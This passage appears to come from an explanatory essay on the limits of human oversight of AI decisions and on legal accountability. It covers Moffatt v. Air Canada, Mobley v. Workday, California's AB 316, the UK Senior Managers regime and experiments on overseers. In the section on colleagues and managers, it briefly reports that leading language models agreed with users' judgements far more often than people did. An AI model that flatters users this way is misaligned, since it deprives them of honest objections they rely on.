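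Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage token human approval. When people have real discretion to override an algorithm, they often use it badly. American judges who receive algorithmic risk scores for defendants frequently override recommendations to release them, and several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The policies that require meaningful human input do not define it precisely. They suggest that the overseer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, but Green finds little evidence that the first two improve decisions and considers the third very hard to achieve.

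His second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

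He also argues that these rules turn a system's operators into moral crumple zones. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked more carefully, but he did not decide to buy and use such a system.

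Green wants governments to demand evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how far the algorithm can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs to account for individual circumstances. A trustworthy algorithm could largely take over decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm was unreliable and the decision needed a lot of discretion, people would decide alone. In intermediate cases, people could use the algorithm only if research showed that it helped them decide.

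If the agency wanted people and an algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the results before the agency could go ahead. Green models this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

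This is a better answer to the competence argument than adding an approver and hoping that decisions improve. But if an agency needs evidence to introduce an algorithm and none to keep its present methods, it may keep human decisions that are worse. In the Vaccaro analysis, people with AI did better on average than people alone. AI systems also change quickly, so a careful experiment with one version may be of little use in judging its replacement a year later.

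### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Only some of them received AI recommendations. The researchers used two AI systems, a generic one that discriminated and one designed to be fair, and followed the experiment with interviews and workshops.

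Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to the European Commission's summary. If human oversight filtered out discrimination, they would have followed the discriminatory system less often.

However, in an earlier account of the project, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". If they had followed 30% of the recommendations from both the fair and the biased system, they would have rejected 70% of the biased advice but also 70% of the fair advice, and their own preferences would have decided those cases. Whether applicants were better off would depend on how biased the overseers were. An overseer who could recognise discrimination might follow 60% of the fair system's advice and only 10% of the biased system's.

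The EDPS adds that participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had spelled those interests out. This weakens the competence argument, because more training in how the AI works would not help someone who sees the bias and thinks her employer wants it. It also bears on the authority argument, because a recruiter authorised to decide for the company still has no right to discriminate on its behalf.

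The experiment is more relevant to Article 14 than studies of doctors are, because it tested the kind of professionals who will oversee these systems. But it compared two particular systems in an experimental task. It does not show how recruiters would behave after months of using a system, or whether a better procedure would have helped them.

### Other duties, better design and regular tests

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it also has requirements for data, documentation, transparency and robustness, so it does not rely on the overseer alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal especially with risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. If the provider has already removed most of the discrimination from a ranking system, the recruiter has less to catch.

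This answers part of Green's criticism, which he made when the Act was still a proposal. He acknowledged that the proposal required providers to assess their systems beforehand, but objected that no policy required anyone to test how well people and the algorithm worked together. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires such a test now. Regulators could reasonably demand one, because a provider could hardly show that people can oversee its system "effectively" without it. If regulators accept a description of the interface instead, Green's objection still applies.

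The EDPS guidance rejects several common assumptions about oversight, including the idea that a decision stops being automated because a person supervises it. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. It also recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and that outside auditors examine how often people follow the system, whether they have enough time, and whether they would do better to form a view before seeing its output. The evidence on whether forming a view first helps is weak, at least for doctors.

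One of its suggestions comes from security screening, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether she spotted them. The logistics company could similarly place invented applications from qualified people low in the ranking. If a recruiter who reviewed properly would rescue half of such applicants, she would have a 1 in 32 chance of missing all five in a set of five. Five invented applications would therefore be enough to expose a recruiter who never looks below the top 30. The company would need many more to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

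A company can also have people review a random sample, but the EDPS warns that this protects only those whose cases are in it. Suppose 12 of the 480 lower-ranked applicants deserved an interview and the recruiter read a random 48 of the 480 applications. On average she would find 1.2 of the 12, with a 28% chance of finding none. Over several vacancies, sampling could still reveal that the system undervalues a certain kind of experience. The company could then correct the ranking for later applicants, but earlier ones would already have lost their chance.

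The EDPS's guidance supports the claim that oversight can improve, but the EDPS does not think that these methods can make a bad system safe to use. Like Green, it wants institutions to review systems before use, and it says that organisations should reject some outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

### Colleagues and managers

Most of these proposals concern one person and one machine. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relations between people: among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people whose cases they decide. A recruiter learns what makes a good planner partly by arguing with colleagues. If a ranking looks so certain that those conversations seem unnecessary, she may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to challenge it. Developers may also not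 know which job titles their software misreads unless recruiters tell them.

Banks also cites a study in which leading language models agreed with their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. A recruiter who discusses her choices with a chatbot instead of a colleague may therefore hear fewer objections.

This theoretical argument does not establish that relations matter more than the interface. Some evidence points that way, from two cases in which a clearer interface would have done little to help. The Polish advisers could change a classification, but their managers discouraged them from doing so. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, the EDPS reports that staff passed many notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

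Good relations can also make people less careful. Peter LoDuca did not check the citations in *Mata* because he trusted his colleague. And if the recruiter's screen showed only names and ranks, she could not learn from discussion with colleagues what the woman ranked 143rd had written.

An inspector enforcing Article 26 would therefore have to check more than whether the recruiter has an override button, which she could do in an afternoon. She would also have to find out whether the recruiter has time to use it and can do so without being penalised. This would require checking how many applications the company expects the recruiter to clear in an hour, and asking what happened to the last person who fell behind because they stopped to read them.

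## Companies and managers held responsible for their AI's decisions

Many organisations let software answer customers or turn down applicants without any employee approving the result. An inspector looking into a rejection then has no recruiter to question. Courts and legislators have instead held the organisation responsible, and sometimes its software supplier or a senior manager. The answerability argument therefore does not depend on a human approver, because others can still be made to explain the decision or pay for the harm.

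### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the lower fare six days later. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy.

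An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website. Rivers had little need for a theory of AI to reject the airline's argument, because it would also have excused the airline for whatever its telephone staff told customers.

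He found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This meant that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on it. The airline pointed to the correct page, but could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (By his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88. He made two addition mistakes of C$10 each, both at Moffatt's expense.)

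Steve Hedley, writing to a mailing list of lawyers, thought the problem "only rather superficially analyzed" and noted that this was a low-level decision (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Both descriptions seem fair. Rivers, the tribunal member, did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough, because Air Canada told him nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape liability for a rare false answer, and the customer would bear the loss.

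The award was also too small to change an airline's behaviour by itself. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose C$650 each, and 20 of them go to a tribunal and win C$812 each. The company pays C$16,240, which is 2.5% of the C$650,000 its customers lost. If fixing the chatbot costs C$50,000, the company has a financial reason to leave it alone, unless it is worried about bad publicity. Holding a company liable gives it a strong reason to prevent harm only if enough victims claim, or if they can claim together.

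### The software vendor as the employer's agent

Job applicants in the United States are trying to bring a collective claim against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

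US federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, meaning a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf and under its control. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the alleged agent was therefore Workday itself, not its software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have given it a job that they traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.

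Lin used a hypothetical example to explain why the law needs to reach vendors. A vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use the tool do not know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law did not reach the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The SCHUFA judgment closed a similar gap in European law.

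Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person sorting CVs, because the law is concerned with the function the employer delegated. But she did not treat every software supplier as the employer's agent. If an employer decides to exclude applicants without a driving licence and the software applies that rule, the vendor has only supplied a tool. Workday's software allegedly did more by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

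The requirement of control is a weak point in the theory. An agent acts under its principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. Lin herself relied on the lack of tight control, since it meant that suing the vendor was not just another way of suing the employer. The employer must therefore have enough control over Workday to make it an agent, but not so much that Workday's own liability would be redundant. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that both conditions can be met because the law requires only a right to control, even if the principal rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. This answer is good in principle but works less well for an employer that does not know what to look for in an audit.

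Lin's ruling, like the early one on nH Predict, does not confirm any of the allegations. She dismissed the plaintiff's claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action on age, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the later additions to the case, including a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its tools assess only qualifications.

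In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", arguing that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer chose whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

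Like the two health insurers, Workday's defence is that people made the decisions, though in this case the people work for its customers. This is a good defence if recruiters read the applications and chose for themselves. But recruiters who rejected everyone below a certain rank without looking contributed no more than the recruiter who never opened the application ranked 143rd. How recruiters used the rankings may differ between employers, and Workday argues that this is why the applicants should not sue as a group.

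Another of Workday's arguments relies on a comparison that could miss a large effect. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Suppose employers normally interview 4% of applicants and the software halves that to 2% for older people. Older applicants' rejection rate would rise only from 96% to 98%, so they would report almost nothing but rejections from both groups of employers, even though the software had halved their chances of an interview. The plaintiffs still have to prove such an effect, and Workday says that their expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation.

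Workday also argued in January that the federal age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, HR Dive reports, a view two federal appeals courts have taken. Lin will hear both November motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, and most probably wouldn't. Many applicants don't know that an employer used AI, which experts cited by Claims Journal give as one reason there are few such lawsuits.

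### Laws against blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, bars the kind of argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. Since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant is known to have won with this defence. Its one example of an attempt is *Moffatt*, and it repeats a news report that attributed the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, although they were Rivers's description of the airline's position. The law is therefore a precaution, whose supporters did not want to wait decades while companies tried the argument in court. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI had behaved,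 and the Senate amended it to make clear that judges should not do so.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that somebody else was also at fault. Suppose a storage company's AI agent misreads a payment record and auctions off the contents of a customer's unit. The company cannot argue in its defence that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake or that the software's developer was mostly to blame. If the customer sues for negligence, she must also show that the company was careless.

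A company could revive the forbidden defence by arguing that it didn't foresee what its agent did, because an agent that works out its own methods will sometimes do things that nobody predicted. But courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. For example, a company that lets an agent auction people's belongings can foresee that the agent may auction the wrong ones.

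Connecticut has a narrower rule for employers. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, explains that since October 2026 an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of an automated hiring tool. Mills describes Connecticut as the first state to remove this defence, but California's law, which covers more than employment, took effect nine months earlier. Connecticut's human rights commission may consider that an employer tested its tool for bias, but it does not have to excuse the employer for that reason. This gives employers some reason to test, though they cannot be sure how much it will help.

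Neither law prevents an organisation from blaming a person. A company that can no longer blame the AI may be more tempted to say that an employee should have noticed the mistake, at least in public or when deciding whom to dismiss.

### A manager named in advance

British financial regulators try to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers regime, a bank gives each of its most senior people a written statement of her responsibilities, and the regulator approves her for the role. If the bank breaks a rule in one of her areas, the regulator can take action against her personally, but it must show that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent or stop the breach.

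Suppose a bank's AI decides 5,000 loan applications a day and starts to refuse people who have recently changed their names, most of them newly married women. If staff spent two minutes checking each decision, the work would take about 167 hours a day, and a reviewer who saw one refusal at a time might never notice the pattern. The manager responsible for lending does not see individual applications, but she could have required tests before the system's launch, weekly figures for different groups of customers, and someone with the power to switch it off. The regulator would ask whether she did these things, and what she did once complaints arrived.

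The test resembles the rule for lawyers who sign court filings, since both punish a failure to take care rather than every bad result. But a senior manager answers for a whole area, including thousands of decisions she never saw, while a lawyer's signature covers one document. She also controls much more than a typical approver. If her staff have too little time to examine cases, she can hire more people, slow the system down or stop using it.

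In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned how useful a human in the loop is for governing AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The evidence from medicine and software supports their doubts about routine approval. But accountability at the top may not work better, because a manager can be fully accountable and still miss a fault that a good reviewer would have caught.

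The phrase "reasonable steps" is also vague when the technology is new. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that the Financial Conduct Authority's recent findings on good practice in the use of AI reveal little about what regulators expect (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). A manager who does not know what counts as enough may collect reports and minutes to protect herself, much like the oversight theatre that Baum and colleagues describe. A bank could still make her a scapegoat by giving her responsibility for a bought-in system that she is not allowed to inspect and has no budget to test. The reasonable-steps test should protect her in that case, if the regulator considers what she was able to do.

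### When the last approver becomes a moral crumple zone

An organisation can limit a person's control and still leave her feeling responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that got into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, they had seven seconds to choose one of six listed actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classified as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. The correct action was available in the first nine situations, but every action led to a crash in the tenth. Participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

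People with a single available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. The abstract reports the same for ratings of the AI, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

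In the last situation, participants with six actions could no more have saved the drone than those with one, yet they felt more responsible for losing it. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have rather than how much control they had. A company could apparently make its staff more willing to accept blame by adding a second button, even if it did nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

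Another explanation is possible, though. Participants with one action had made better decisions in the first nine rounds because the AI left them only the correct action. The others had crashed more drones through their own choices and may have had those crashes in mind when they answered. The experiment also measured only how responsible participants felt. A moral crumple zone depends on how much others blame a person, and nobody asked managers, judges or the public to assess these overseers.

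A better test for a moral crumple zone is whether a careful colleague with the approver's screen, workload and powers would have prevented the harm. If so, it is fair to blame the approver for at least part of it; otherwise, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. A careful colleague of Peter LoDuca's would have looked up the cases in *Mata*. A careful caseworker in the housing office would have approved the same letter, because she could not have seen the bank statements. A careful overseer would also have crashed the drone on its last flight, whether with one action or with six.

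An approver who misses an error should be compared with a colleague working under realistic conditions. Almost anyone could catch a particular error if they knew it was coming, but the approver may have had seventy letters to read that afternoon. An organisation could measure how often reviewers catch each kind of error by planting examples, as is done in security screening. If 90 out of 100 reviewers catch an error, someone who misses it has probably been careless. If only five catch it, disciplining the other 95 would be unfair and would do little to protect anyone.

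The drone experiment also raises doubts about whether some jobs need a human approver. Greying out actions improved people's decisions only when one action was left, which gave them nothing to decide. If an AI is reliable enough to narrow the options to one, the company could let it act and take responsibility for the result, as Air Canada had to. Requiring a person to approve the only option would add someone to blame without making the drone safer.

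### Why an AI cannot answer for itself

Suing the airline's chatbot or Workday's software itself would not have been useful. The law firm Baker Botts traces the thinking behind AB 316 to IBM's 1979 point that a computer cannot be held accountable.

The simplest reason is that an AI owns nothing under current law. If the chatbot had been ordered to pay the C$812.02, Moffatt would have had nothing to collect. A legislature could require every autonomous system to have insurance or a fund of its own, but the company that uses the AI would normally have to pay for it.

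Deterrence is a deeper problem, because for now penalties can deter only the people who build, buy and configure an AI system. A fine makes a lawyer more careful because she wants to keep the money. Developers can train a model to avoid certain behaviour, but this is more like repairing a faulty lift than punishing someone, and they will do it only if they have a reason to. It is also unclear what a court would punish, because thousands of copies of a model can run at once and a company can switch to another model the next day. An AI may well take a penalty into account if its instructions mention one, and future systems might even have interests that a threat could affect.

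Finally, people who have been harmed want someone to answer to them. A chatbot can produce an explanation and an apology in seconds, but the explanation may not describe how it reached its output, and it loses nothing by apologising. It can pay a refund or change a policy only if the company has given it that power, and the company then has to keep the promise.

However, people do blame machines. In the drone experiment, participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer. Faas and colleagues conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, contrary to most philosophical accounts, which reserve that status for beings with the capacities of a typical adult human. But the participants may have meant only that the AI caused the crash. They had to say whether "the system was responsible for the crash", and one can say that ice was responsible for a car crash without thinking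 that the ice did wrong.

One objection is that companies are not human either. A tribunal held Air Canada liable even though an airline has no conscience and cannot feel shame. If the law can treat an airline as a person, it could in principle do the same for a chatbot.

Holding a company liable affects the people who own it and work for it. When it pays damages, its shareholders lose money. Its directors can lose their jobs, a court can make its employees testify, and a regulator can ban its managers. These people can also change what the company does next. If an AI were a legal person, liability would have the same effect only if a person or company were behind it, and it would then be simpler to hold that person or company liable directly.

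This reply shows that legal liability does not depend on being human, and that it can fail even for ordinary companies when the people behind them have arranged to lose very little. Suppose an airline could make its chatbot a legal person with a fund of $1 million, and the chatbot then cost customers $5 million. The customers would recover 20 cents of each dollar they lost, and the airline would keep the rest of its money. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes a law review article by Michael Duffy, who warns that legal personhood for AI could let those who profit from it avoid liability in this way. In 1978 the US Supreme Court said much the same about companies, ruling in a passage that Lin quotes in *Mobley* that an employer cannot escape its duties by handing a discriminatory programme to "corporate shells".
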